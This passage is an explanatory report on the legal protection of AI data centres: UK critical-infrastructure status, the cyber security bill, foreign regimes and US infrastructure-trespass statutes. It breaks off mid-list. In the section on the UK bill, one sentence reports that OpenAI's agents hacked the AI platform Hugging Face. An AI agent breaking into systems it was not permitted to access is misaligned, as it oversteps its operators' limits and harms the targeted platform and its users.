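# Legal protection of AI data centres against trespass, sabotage and disruptive protest

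## AI data centres and the acts the law tells apart

A data centre is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. An AI compute facility is a data centre whose operator uses it mainly to train or run artificial-intelligence models. As companies have built more and larger ones, the sites have drawn protests, blockades and break-ins. Governments have begun to treat data centres as critical infrastructure, meaning systems and assets whose loss would seriously harm security, the economy, public health or essential services. The British government did so in September 2024.

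Two layers of law protect AI data centres against people who want to enter, obstruct or damage them. Ordinary law protects a data centre as it protects a warehouse or a farm, through the rules on trespass, criminal damage and arson. Special law applies only to places or sectors that lawmakers or ministers have singled out, and it usually brings heavier penalties or wider offences. Supporters of special law think ordinary law is too weak for sites on which so much depends. Critics object that the definitions are vague and that ordinary offences are already sufficient.

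### What the fence surrounds

The server halls at the centre of the site are long rooms of racks that hold processors, storage and networking equipment. In an AI facility, most racks hold specialised chips, which draw far more power than ordinary servers and turn nearly all of it into heat. Other equipment powers and cools the racks. A substation lowers the voltage of grid power, and batteries supply electricity during a power cut until generators start. Chillers, pumps and often a large water supply remove the heat. Fibre-optic cables connect the halls to outside networks. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that Memphis listed much the same equipment in a draft law on large data centres.

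Fences, gates, cameras and guards usually protect a data centre, but the power lines, water mains and fibre it needs cross other people's land, sometimes for miles. Someone can therefore cut off the data centre without setting foot on it.

In the House of Commons Library briefing *Data centres*, Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) sort the facilities by use and ownership. A single organisation owns and runs an enterprise data centre for its own purposes. In a co-location centre, an outside company runs the building and rents space to customers. Hyperscale centres are the massive facilities of cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and AI data centres specialise in the heavy computing that AI development needs. The types overlap, since a cloud provider can train AI models in a hyperscale site, and a co-location building may hold a bank's records in one room and an AI company's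 chips in the next.

What a data centre does matters more to the public than who owns it. Training a large model means running thousands of chips together for weeks or months. The software saves its progress at intervals, so after an outage engineers can restart from the last save. The project is delayed by the repairs and by redoing the work since that save, which can cost the company a lot of money on an expensive run. An outage at a data centre that hosts patient records, bank payments or a benefits system can disrupt services the public relies on. A hospital, for example, may lose access to its records within seconds unless a second site takes over. Facilities that run finished AI models for customers fall somewhere between, depending on who the customers are. These differences aren't visible from outside, and a law that protects "data centres" as a class covers all of them alike.

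### Civil wrongs, crimes and states of mind

Trespass means entering or staying on land without permission. Under civil law, the landowner can sue the intruder for damages or ask a court for an injunction, an order to stay away, without proving that the intruder broke anything. An honest mistake about the boundary is generally not a defence. Someone who disobeys an injunction can be imprisoned for contempt of court, even though the original claim is civil.

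Trespass is a crime only where a statute makes it one. The police can then arrest the intruder, and the state prosecutes. In England and Wales, a person who merely walks onto private land usually commits no crime. US states commonly make it a crime if the person knew that entry was forbidden, or if a fence, a sign or a spoken order gave notice.

American law also grades crimes by seriousness. A misdemeanour usually carries at most a year in a local jail. A felony can carry more than a year in prison. Federal law also bars people convicted of felonies from possessing firearms, and many states suspend their right to vote. A legislature that raises trespass at certain sites from a misdemeanour to a felony therefore adds these consequences to the longer possible sentence. Parliament abolished the distinction between felonies and misdemeanours for England and Wales in 1967. The nearest equivalent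 there is the distinction between summary offences, which magistrates try, and indictable offences, which can go before a jury in the Crown Court.

Most serious crimes require a state of mind as well as an act. The state of mind a statute requires often decides whether a reckless protester faces the same charge as a saboteur. A person intends a result when they aim to bring it about. A person is reckless when they see a risk and take it without good reason. Suppose two people climb into a data centre. One cuts a cable to shut the servers down, and so intends the disruption. The other lights a flare beside a fuel tank, knowing that it might start a fire but hoping that it will not, and so is reckless about the fire. A statute that requires intent to disrupt the site covers only the first person, but one that requires only recklessness may cover both.

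### From the roadside to armed attack

The mildest act is a protest on a public road. KSL's *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* reports that a dozen people gathered in front of a data centre on the outskirts of Berlin on 6 November 2026 to object to the pace of construction in Germany. The law mostly protects such protests. The First Amendment guarantees speech and assembly in the United States, and the European Convention on Human Rights does so in Europe. Police may regulate a protest's traffic, noise and location, within limits that courts enforce.

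Blocking a gate falls under the law of obstruction. Dowd, in *Project Blue protesters attempt to block vehicles at construction site*, reports that a few dozen people protested against a planned data centre near Tucson, Arizona, and some stepped in front of trucks at its locked gates. Sheriff's officers cleared the road after several minutes, and two vehicles drove out. Nobody tried to enter, and the officers arrested no one. Police can usually deal with such a blockade using the offences of obstructing a road or disobeying an order to move. Some legislatures have added interference offences, which punish disruption of infrastructure even if nobody enters or damages the site.

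A resident who walks across an open, unfenced building site to photograph felled trees commits civil trespass. Whether this is also a crime depends on the state or country, and often on whether the resident was given notice, for example by a "keep out" sign.

Cutting a fence removes most of that doubt. The fence is damaged property, and whoever cut it can hardly claim not to have known that the owner wanted people out. In a recent example from Amsterdam, protesters broke into the construction site of a new Microsoft data centre on the same Friday as the Berlin gathering. KSL reports that some climbed a crane and set off flares, and that Dutch police detained 150 to 200 people on suspicion of trespassing. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*, which relies on machine translations of Dutch sources, adds that the organisers had planned a peaceful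 action and that a second group joined it and broke through the fences. If that is right, people with different intentions were on the same land, and a court would have to tell them apart.

Damaging equipment is criminal damage, which American statutes often call criminal mischief or vandalism. The Dutch police also alleged damage and theft at the Microsoft site, though the published accounts do not make clear what anyone broke. Many US states grade the offence by the value of the loss. A single rack of AI chips can cost millions of dollars, so anyone who wrecks one has probably already committed a felony under ordinary law. In England, a person who enters a building as a trespasser intending to damage something inside commits burglary, even if they damage nothing. Sabotage laws add further offences where the aim is to impair the facility.

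Arson is damage by fire, and legislatures punish it far more heavily than other damage because fire endangers people; in England the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. An armed attack falls under the laws on attempted murder, assault and firearms, and sometimes terrorism. *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S.*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an example of each: a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and 13 shots at the home of a city councillor in Indianapolis. Prosecutors could bring the gravest charges in both cases without a data-centre statute.

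This order ranks acts by the force people use, but more force does not always mean more harm to a service. One person who shuts a cooling valve at a working site might interrupt payments or access to medical records, while a crowd that tears down the fence of a half-built site would not. Both the Tucson blockade and the Amsterdam break-in took place at construction sites, where the immediate loss was building time.

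### How large the opposition is, and how lawful

Most Americans do not want a data centre near them. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 per cent of Americans surveyed on 2–18 March 2026 opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48 per cent strongly and 23 per cent somewhat. In the same survey, 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear plant. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,531 adults for Reuters between 3 and 8 June and found that 57 per cent opposed a data centre in their community and 14 per cent were in favour.

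Wording probably explains much of the gap between 71 and 57 per cent. Ipsos let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and 28 per cent did. Gallup (2026) shows no such option in its published results. Gallup also asked about a centre built to support AI, whereas Ipsos mentioned streaming and cloud storage alongside AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked twice, which makes it the better guide to the trend. Its *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports 61 per cent opposed between 16 June and 19 July, up 12 points in four months.

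Why people object is less clear. In Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026), Miquel Vila, lead analyst at the tracking project Data Center Watch, says that some opponents with no data centre nearby see the buildings as the embodiment of AI and hope to stop AI by stopping them. Gallup found that other motives were more common. Half of the opponents it questioned in April named the use of water, energy and other resources, and many others named traffic, the loss of land or higher bills. The difference has some legal relevance because a neighbour worried about water mainly wants a project refused, while someone who wants to halt AI also has a reason to oppose facilities that are already running.

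Protests against data centres have spread widely, though many are small. Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026) reports that opponents held 142 protests in 42 states on 18 July 2026. The coordinating group, HumansFirst, had no national headcount. About a dozen people attended in Atlanta, about a dozen in Tyler, Texas, and around 50 in Imperial County, California. In Britain, The Ecologist announced two days of action by local campaigners from 27 February. Organisers of the November protests in Europe listed events in 15 countries.

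Opponents have won much more from councils, governors and ballots than at any gate. Their usual aim is a moratorium, a temporary stop on permits or construction:

- By June 2026 local officials had proposed more than 120 moratoria in 38 states, according to Fortune. By 5 August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, as Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found.
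- Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, which Governor Janet Mills vetoed on 24 April. New York became the first state to impose one on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state permits for hyperscale centres for up to a year. McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation*, a law firm's guide for developers, sets out both cases and counts moratorium bills in at least 15 states.
- On 3 November voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. For the whole year up to 4 November, Greenwood gives Ballotpedia's count of 46 out of 47.

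Some of these laws do not stop construction. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counts 47 state bills and resolutions that had passed by the end of July, of which 16 imposed new regulation on data centres. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, but the election results are consistent with these findings. None of these measures makes it more lawful to enter a site. A moratorium binds developers and permit offices, and data centres already operating keep all their legal protection.

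Arrests remain few compared with this activity. Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting* (2026) reports a count by the news site Futurism, which found that most of the 37 had acted peacefully. The count is probably incomplete, and it covers arrests rather than convictions. Even so, Dutch police detained several times as many people in one day in Amsterdam. Some of the American arrests happened nowhere near a data centre. In April an officer removed a 26-year-old man from a county board meeting in Imperial County and arrested him after he cheered another speaker. In Los Angeles Times' *Man speaking against data center arrested at Imperial County board meeting* (2026), he said the charges included trespassing and threatening a public official, and he denied making the threat. *United States and Canada Overview* (2026), by ACLED, which records protests and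 political violence worldwide, links the spread of data centres to a sharp rise in demonstrations and to a violent attack on a public official in April.

Ordinary law already provides some way to deal with every act from blocking a gate to firing a gun, and the great majority of opponents have done nothing that calls for a legal response. Any special protection for data centres has to be judged on what it adds to existing law, and on whether it applies only to people who mean to disable the machines or also to a photographer on open ground and a crowd at the gate.

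## What designation as critical infrastructure does

The British government's decision in September 2024 to class data centres as critical national infrastructure (CNI) changed no criminal offence. Someone who climbed a data centre's fence the day after the announcement faced the same law as the day before. Announcements of this kind are easy to misread, because governments use the word "designation" for three different arrangements:

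- Under a policy status, officials treat a sector as a priority. Operators get advice, contacts and help in an emergency, and take on no legal duties in return.
- Under a regulatory status, operators of certain facilities must meet security standards and report incidents, and a regulator can fine them if they fail.
- A statutory list names the places or sectors that a criminal offence protects. Only this arrangement changes the charges that a prosecutor can bring against an outsider.

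Designation as critical infrastructure, whether in policy or in regulation, does not by itself create a criminal offence. English judges held in the *Case of Proclamations* (1610) that the king could not create an offence by proclamation without Parliament. In *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts can punish only what Congress has made a crime. A legislature therefore has to write the offence, or give a minister the power to extend it.

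A criminal law can, however, use a list of critical infrastructure written elsewhere. The US federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer sentences for computer crimes that disrupt critical infrastructure, and their definition is close to the general federal one. If lawmakers define an offence by reference to a policy category, officials who widen the category also widen the offence, so it is important to check whose list an infrastructure offence uses.

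### What CNI status gave British operators

Critical national infrastructure (CNI) is a policy category that no Act of Parliament defines. The government opened a consultation on the security of data infrastructure in December 2023 and added data centres to the category in September 2024. They were the first addition since space and defence in 2015, according to The Stack's *Data centres classified as critical national infrastructure*.

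The UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals* lists data centres alongside energy and water systems, and describes government support in critical incidents as the main benefit. Ministers promised a dedicated team of senior officials to watch for threats, help with coordinating the emergency services, and priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency. This support would help an operator during a flood or a ransomware attack.

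CNI status is less useful for controlling access to a site. It gives security guards no power of arrest, creates no exclusion zone and does not let an operator close a public footpath. It also does not establish that a given building is critical. The National Protective Security Authority, which advises on physical security, tells operators that not everything within a national infrastructure sector counts as critical.

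The designation also imposed few obligations on operators. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that data centres have had no statutory minimum standards for cyber security or resilience. More than two years after the designation, Parliament is still considering the bill that would set them. The offence of interfering with "key national infrastructure" uses a separate list of infrastructure.

CNI status could gain legal consequences as other laws refer to it. Deutschlandfunk's *Cybersicherheit* (2026) reported on 3 December that the government plans to ban ransom payments by the whole public sector and by essential facilities such as power stations and transport infrastructure. If ministers defined those facilities by CNI sector, a data-centre company could no longer pay hackers to unlock its systems. The ban would bind the victim of the attack without changing the attacker's legal position.

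### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Legal duties for operators were proposed separately, in a bill that followed the designation. Morgan Lewis' *New UK cybersecurity measures for data centers and managed service providers* (2025) explains that the existing Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 cover operators in transport, energy, drinking water, health and digital infrastructure, along with some digital services such as cloud computing. The bill would add data centres as a new kind of essential service.

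It does so by defining a "data centre service". BCLP's *Meeting the cyber security challenge* paraphrases this as providing a physical structure with an area for hosting, connecting and operating IT equipment, together with the infrastructure that supports the equipment. A briefing on the legal site Mondaq counts the electricity supply, cooling, environmental controls and security systems as supporting infrastructure, so the definition extends well beyond the server halls. Gowling WLG reads it as excluding small server rooms and buildings not designed for the purpose.

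Whether a data centre has duties depends on its rated IT load, which is the power its installed computers receive in normal operation, excluding cooling. A UK government factsheet gives a threshold of 1 megawatt (MW) for data centres in general and 10 MW for enterprise data centres, which serve only their owner's IT needs. A rack of recent AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so ten such racks can reach 1 MW and a hundred can reach 10 MW.

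According to Gowling WLG, the gap exists because an outage at a smaller enterprise site is less likely to affect services that many people and businesses rely on. In committee on 5 February 2026, the minister said the government had set the thresholds to capture the data centres whose disruption would do most harm while sparing smaller operators (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). The thresholds therefore use megawatts as a proxy for public importance, which works well enough for a building full of other companies' servers but much less well for an AI training site.

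Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the sector. Gowling WLG describes it as sharing the role with the science department, which would set the framework while Ofcom handled inspections and enforcement. The minister told the committee that government amendments would make Ofcom the regulator, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the science department has since ceased to exist. Either way, operators would deal with Ofcom. Their main duties would be these:

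- They must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems on which the service depends. A code of practice would fill in the detail.
- They must register with Ofcom within three months.
- They must send a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it, and a full report within 72 hours. Near misses count if they could have had a significant impact.
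- They must warn customers whom the incident has probably harmed.

According to Mondaq, the maximum fine for serious failures is £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For lesser failures it is £10 million or 2 per cent. Ministers could also order an operator to take specific steps against a threat to national security.

None of these duties applies to anyone outside the company. If an intruder disabled the chillers at a large co-location centre and the servers shut down, prosecutors would use the ordinary law of criminal damage. The operator would probably have to report the outage to Ofcom within a day. Ofcom might then ask why the chillers were so easy to reach and, in a serious case, fine the company. The bill could lead to higher fences and more guards by making operators answerable for weak security.

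As of early December 2026, the bill is not law. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025, the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, and the Lords examined it in committee in September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Lords will consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Gowling WLG expects royal assent before the end of the year, but the duties would begin only when ministers bring them into force through further regulations.

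The scope could still change slightly. Microsoft has asked Parliament to exclude data centres that a cloud provider runs solely for its own cloud service, because the company would otherwise be regulated twice for the same operations, as a cloud service and as a data centre. The changes discussed most in the Lords concern software and suppliers. Peers added a clause on AI agents, which Miller's *Cyber security* connects to OpenAI's agents hacking the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

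### "Nationally significant" and "strategic" data centres

Since January 2026, a developer in England has been able to ask the government to treat a proposed data centre as a nationally significant infrastructure project. If ministers agree, the Secretary of State decides the application instead of the local planning authority, as Clark and colleagues explain. This matters to opponents because a local council is much easier to lobby than a minister. This planning status does not affect what happens to someone who enters the site. It also applies only to a project and its permission, so a data centre that opened years ago under ordinary planning rules does not have it, even if many hospitals depend on that data centre.

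The term "strategic" comes from the Data Centre Covenant, which the government published on 28 October 2026. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) describes the covenant as a bargain. A developer pays a fair share of energy costs, invests in the local community, meets environmental standards, creates jobs, buys British and strengthens national security, for example by providing secure computing for the health service. In return, a data centre that the government judges strategic can move towards the front of the queue for a grid connection. An "exceptionally strategic" one may also get approval for temporary generators on site while it waits.

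The Covenant is voluntary, and the government has not yet defined "strategic". A draft National Policy Statement with the same date would turn several of the tests into criteria for deciding large planning applications in England. The government has also named five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get faster grid connections and cheaper energy.

A company could truthfully advertise a new data centre as critical, nationally significant and strategic. "Critical" means that officials will help in an emergency, "nationally significant" means that a minister rather than the council granted permission, and "strategic" means that the building got its electricity early, so none of these labels is a warning to trespassers.

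### The federal definition in the United States

Congress adopted a general definition of critical infrastructure in 2001, in 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e). It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, that are "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have "a debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, national public health or safety, or any combination of these. The test is how much their loss would harm the country, so a facility's building type or power supply does not by itself determine whether it qualifies. The section does not list sites or set penalties.

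Presidents have organised the policy by sector. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22, of April 2024, kept the 16 sectors from an earlier directive, including energy, financial services, communications and information technology. Data centres had no sector of their own. Most fit within information technology, whose lead agency is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. A building where telephone and internet networks connect also belongs with communications, and one that runs a bank's payments also matters to the financial sector.

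Belonging to a sector mostly means being invited to cooperate, for example by sharing threat information. The memorandum also directed CISA to compile a non-public list of "systemically important entities", organisations whose failure would have national effects. Being listed is closer to true designation than belonging to a sector is, but the list, too, is a tool for setting the government's priorities.

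In March 2025, President Trump ordered officials to review the memorandum and related policies, and to recommend changes or replacements. He wanted the government to concentrate on particular risks instead of preparing for every kind of hazard. A president can change the critical infrastructure sectors without Congress, which is another reason not to base criminal law on them.

In July 2025 Trump signed a separate order to speed up federal permits for large data centres. It covers facilities that need more than 100 MW of new load for AI work, including training. Like the British planning labels, it helps developers build but does not change how the law treats trespassers.

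The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 may create binding duties. It directs CISA to require certain organisations in the 16 sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and later postponed its target date for the final rule to May 2026. The Act binds no operator until a final rule takes effect. In criminal law, it is mostly the states that define which facilities count as critical infrastructure, and many have written their own lists for trespass offences.

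### Laws that look at who the customers are

The European Union divides the subject between two 2022 directives, one of which, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, deals with physical threats such as sabotage and natural disasters. It gave governments until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations that provide essential services in 11 sectors, including digital infrastructure. Organisations in most sectors must then assess their risks and protect their premises, and the directive mentions fencing, barriers and perimeter monitoring. Critical entities in digital infrastructure, such as data-centre providers, have these duties only if a member state chooses to impose them.

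Data centre operators' duties come from the second directive, NIS2, which covers cyber security but also requires them to protect the physical surroundings of their systems. It applies to medium-sized and large providers of data centre services, but its preamble excludes in-house data centres, which a company owns and runs for its own purposes. The British bill, by contrast, brings in-house sites under the regulator once they reach 10 MW. Gowling WLG describes the bill as matching European protection, which is true of co-location centres but not of in-house ones.

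Germany's umbrella law on critical infrastructure, the KRITIS-Dachgesetz, implements the directive on physical threats. The Bundestag passed it in January 2026, weeks after arsonists cut the electricity to about 45,000 households in Berlin. German law generally treats a facility as critical if it serves at least 500,000 people. For data centres, a regulation under the country's IT security law sets the equivalent threshold at 3.5 MW of power under contract to customers. The umbrella law largely follows the European split between physical and cyber-security rules, and leaves the duties of IT operators to the cyber-security rules.

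Under Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, a data centre becomes a critical asset if its operator uses it mainly to store or process data for a government body, or to hold business-critical data for another operator of critical infrastructure. The operator must then register the asset, manage its risks and report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. In an emergency, the government can direct the operator's response and, as a last resort, have its own cyber agency step in. The minister can also privately declare an individual asset critical if publicity would create a risk.

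Singapore passed a law on 7 October 2026 that uses both approaches. According to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*, any operator of a data centre with a critical IT load of 3 MW or more will need an environmental licence. Only major co-location and cloud facilities of 10 MW or more will need a security licence.

### A 300 MW site with no customers

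Suppose a company builds a 300 MW AI data centre, owns it outright and uses it only to train its own models. No bank, hospital or member of the public sends it any data, so nobody outside the company would notice an outage on the day it happened.

| Scheme | What decides the matter | Result for the site |
|---|---|---|
| UK CNI status | Officials' view of the sector and the asset | In the sector, though perhaps not critical itself |
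| UK cyber bill | Rated IT load | Covered once the duties are in force |
| UK planning and Covenant labels | A minister's decision | Eligible to apply |
| US federal definition | National effect of losing it | Doubtful |
| US permitting order of July 2025 | New load for AI above 100 MW | Eligible |
| EU NIS2 directive | Whether it serves others | Outside, as an in-house site |
| German rules | Power under contract to customers | Probably outside |
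| Australian Act | Whose data it holds | Outside, unless the minister declares it critical |
| Singapore's law | Size, and for security also the type of service | Environmental licence only |

In Britain, where the result is clearest, Ofcom would regulate a 300 MW site based on its electricity supply, even though an outage would interrupt no public service. The Covenant asks new data centres to achieve a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, which means the whole site draws at most 1.3 times as much power as its computers. At exactly 1.3, the site would have an IT load of about 230 MW, 23 times the threshold for a facility that serves only its owner.

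Several of these answers would change if the developer of the models rented the data centre, as AI companies often do, even though the chips, the fence and the harm from an outage would be the same. A property company that owned the building and leased it to the developer would be providing a data centre service to someone else. NIS2 would then apply to the landlord if it was large enough, and the site would far exceed the German threshold of 3.5 MW. In Britain the relevant threshold would fall to 1 MW.

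The US definition is the hardest to apply because it depends on what counts as a national loss. A company might argue that the country's security and economy depend on staying ahead in AI, so a long stoppage at a major training site would harm the nation as well as the firm. This is more plausible when computing capacity is concentrated in a few large sites. A 300 MW site in Britain, for example, would equal about 15 per cent of the country's present data-centre capacity of roughly 2 GW. But the statute refers to a "debilitating" impact, and a delay to a future product is hard to describe that way while other sites can take over the work. The case would be stronger if the armed forces were waiting for that particular model, or if very few sites could train it.

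Theft may be a more serious danger at an AI data centre than an outage. A trained model is a set of files, and a foreign government that copied them would gain something valuable even if the servers kept running. Laws on essential services mainly address interruption, so they deal poorly with theft. The British bill does better than most because it covers incidents that affect the security of systems as well as the continuity of service.

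None of the results in the table would allow a prosecutor to bring a new charge against someone who cut this site's fence. The available charges depend on the criminal statutes, some of which explicitly protect data centres, regardless of who their customers are.

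## Trespass laws with heavier penalties for infrastructure sites

Nearly half of US states have critical-infrastructure trespass laws, which punish trespass more heavily if the land holds a listed facility, such as a refinery or a power station. Legislators wrote most of these laws with oil and gas pipelines in mind. Several do not list data centres, so a prosecutor may first have to argue that the law covers the site.

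### Standing Rock and the first model bill

In 2016 and early 2017, thousands of people camped near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota to stop the Dakota Access oil pipeline, and some walked onto the construction sites. In 2017, Oklahoma passed one of the first new laws with heavier penalties for infrastructure sites, a year after Alabama passed a law against entering critical infrastructure. Under the Oklahoma text that PocketLaw reproduces, anyone who wilfully damages or tampers with equipment at a listed facility faces up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. An organisation that conspired with them is fined ten times as much, or $1 million.

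The approach then spread through the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which state legislators and companies draft model bills. WyoFile reported that Wyoming's 2018 bill closely mirrored a model on ALEC's website. The bill also introduced its list of facilities in almost the same words as the Oklahoma law in Justia's *2025 Oklahoma Statutes* (2025).

Greenpeace counted 22 states with laws of this kind in 2023 and added a 23rd, Florida, in 2024. Greenpeace campaigns against these laws. Its count covers those that protect fossil-fuel sites, so it does not show how many protect data centres. The *US Protest Law Tracker*, from ICNL, a group that defends freedom of assembly, covers every kind of restriction on protest. It lists 356 bills in 45 states between January 2017 and October 2025, of which 55 became law.

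### Wyoming's bill named data centres

The Wyoming Legislature's *Crimes against critical infrastructure* (2018) covered "A data center or supercomputing center" if a fence completely enclosed the site or clear signs forbade entry. Simple trespass was a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. Trespass with intent to impede operations or tamper with equipment was a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of $10,000 to $100,000. An organisation that encouraged the felony faced a fine of up to $1 million.

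The House passed more than a dozen amendments. According to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's summary, *Crimes against critical infrastructure* (2018), entry was never more than a misdemeanour in the final version, and the felony required at least $1,000 of damage. The maximum fine for organisations fell to $100,000. Data centres stayed on the list, according to AP's *Critical Infrastructure Bill Passes Wyoming Legislature*. The sponsor argued that an attack on such facilities could have national repercussions, while opponents feared that the bill would stop peaceful protest.

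Governor Matt Mead vetoed the bill. He supported its aim, but wrote that it created "new crimes for activities already covered by other statutes", left out construction sites and protected ordinary property as well as critical infrastructure. His examples of ordinary property were irrigation dams and fenced storage, which could include a rancher's hay barn. The same objection could apply to data centres, because the bill neither defined the term nor set a minimum size.

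The Senate voted 20 to 5 to override the veto, according to LegiScan's *Crimes against critical infrastructure* (2018). The override failed in the House, where it got 20 of the 40 votes it needed, so the bill's wording on data centres did not become law. Eleven representatives who had voted for the bill changed sides, and one of them told WyoFile that the legislature had been rushing.

### How the offence works

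Most of these laws have the same parts, but small differences in wording can turn a fine into a felony.

West Virginia's law has a closed list of 23 types of facility. Alabama's lists 25, but its definition "includes, but is not limited to" them, so a prosecutor can argue that an unlisted site is similar enough to count. Construction sites are a common gap. Louisiana covers any site where a listed facility is being built or improved, according to the text on FindLaw. West Virginia's definition of "critical infrastructure" includes the words "under any state of construction", but the trespass offence uses another term, "critical infrastructure facility", whose definition omits them. This could matter for data centres, since the crowds in Tucson and Amsterdam both went to building sites.

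The requirement for a fence or sign is meant to ensure that people know they are entering forbidden land. Under the Florida Senate's *Offenses involving critical infrastructure; improper tampering; civil remedies; trespass on critical infrastructure* (2024), the operator of most listed facilities must have taken steps to keep people out, and the intruder must have had notice from a fence, a sign or a direct warning. Arkansas, however, does not require signs on rural land, according to the text on Counsel Stack, and Greenpeace describes a 2025 Montana bill that would have removed the requirement altogether.

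These offences usually require the intruder to enter on purpose, knowing that they have no permission. The Texas offence, set out in Public.Law's *Tex. Gov't Code Section 424.053*, also requires an intent to damage or destroy the facility, and it is a defence that the person meant to cause only superficial damage. Someone who goes in to paint a slogan on a wall would probably have that defence.

Legislatures differ most on what makes trespass a felony. In Florida, Louisiana and Arkansas, entry alone can be a felony. In Kansas, according to LegiPlex (2025), simple trespass is a misdemeanour and only an aggravated form is a felony. Texas has a second offence for an intruder who intentionally or knowingly interrupts the facility's operation (Public.Law, *Tex. Gov't Code Section 424.052*).

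Under Alabama's 2022 law, the penalty depends on what happens during the trespass. The law added pipelines and mining operations to the list of protected sites and left entry as a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail and a $6,000 fine. A trespasser who also interrupts or interferes with operations commits a felony, punishable by one to ten years in prison. If guards switch off a machine because a protester is standing next to it, a prosecutor could argue that the protester interrupted operations. The Alabama Legislature's *SB54* (2025), which amends the same section, requires only criminal negligence for the felony, so a protester could commit it without intending or foreseeing the interruption. Another 2025 Alabama bill would have made entry itself a felony, but it failed.

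In West Virginia, people who agree to trespass at a listed facility can be fined up to $1,000 each for conspiracy if the trespass then happens. Louisiana's heaviest conspiracy penalties apply only to damage that foreseeably threatens more than one life. Each conspirator then faces up to 12 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to another section of state law on FindLaw.

Organisations can be liable in several ways. Oklahoma multiplies the fine for organisations, and Alabama's 2022 law extended the definition of "person" to include nonprofits. In West Virginia, anyone who pays someone to trespass can be liable for property damage the trespasser causes. The payment has to be for trespassing, so a group that hired a bus for a lawful rally should not be liable if a passenger later climbed a fence, though a cautious group might still decide against hiring one.

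### Which laws cover a data centre

An Oregon statute in force lists "a data center" as critical infrastructure, according to the text LegiPlex (2025) quotes from a bill to amend it. But the list is used for the state's domestic-terrorism offences and does not cover someone who merely enters a site.

Louisiana's trespass law comes closest to covering AI data centres. An amendment added "data network internet facilities" (the Louisiana Legislature's digest says "data network facilities"), and the same item covers communications equipment and fibre-optic lines. A co-location centre where networks connect fits that description well, while a site that only trains AI models fits it less well. The operator of a training site could still argue that it qualifies because a network joins its thousands of chips and fibre links it to the internet.

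Two Louisiana bills expanded the law in 2026, but neither added the term "data centers". The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 1033* (2026) added airports, government facilities and military installations, among other sites, and its *House Bill No. 429* (2026) added drinking-water systems and oil fields. House Bill No. 429 also extended "unauthorized entry" to drone flights over a site and malicious interference with the computers that run it, so a hacker in another state can now commit the offence.

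The statutes of Florida, Alabama and West Virginia do not name data centres. Prosecutors can still argue that they apply, because all three lists include electrical substations, and a large data centre often has its own. West Virginia punishes trespass on "property containing a critical infrastructure facility". Read literally, this covers all of a data centre's land if a substation stands anywhere on it. Alabama and Louisiana use the phrase "in whole or in part", which supports a similar reading. The wording favours the prosecutor, although a judge might object that the legislature wanted to protect the substation and not an office 300 metres away.

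Florida also protects computers that a critical-infrastructure company owns, operates or uses. If a water company rents servers in a data centre, someone who tampers with those servers and disrupts the water supply commits a felony punishable by up to 15 years in prison. As in Australia's regulatory scheme, the protection depends on who the customer is, so it would not cover an AI company's training run in the same data centre.

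### West Virginia in 2025 and four bills in 2026

The West Virginia Legislature's *House Bill 3504* (2025) rewrote an existing law with effect from 10 July 2025. It added the hardware, software and other digital property of any listed facility, but not data centres as such. Its main penalties are these:

| Act | Class | Fine | Imprisonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing trespass | Misdemeanour | $250 to $1,000 | 30 days to 1 year |
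| Trespass intending to damage the facility or impede its operations | Misdemeanour | $100 to $1,000 | Up to 1 year |
| Damage above $2,500 | Felony | $3,000 to $10,000 | 1 to 5 years |
| Second conviction for such damage | Felony | $10,000 to $15,000 | 2 to 10 years |

A court can impose the fine, the imprisonment or both. The minimums in the first two rows look like a drafting mistake, because a trespasser who intends to wreck the equipment faces a lower minimum than one who intends no harm.

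The law also exempts "the right to free speech or assembly", including protest and picketing. A defendant who protested inside the fence could invoke this exemption but would probably fail, because the First Amendment generally does not give people a right to protest on private land against the owner's wishes. The exemption is more useful to people protesting on the pavement outside.

Legislators in at least four other states considered infrastructure bills in 2026:

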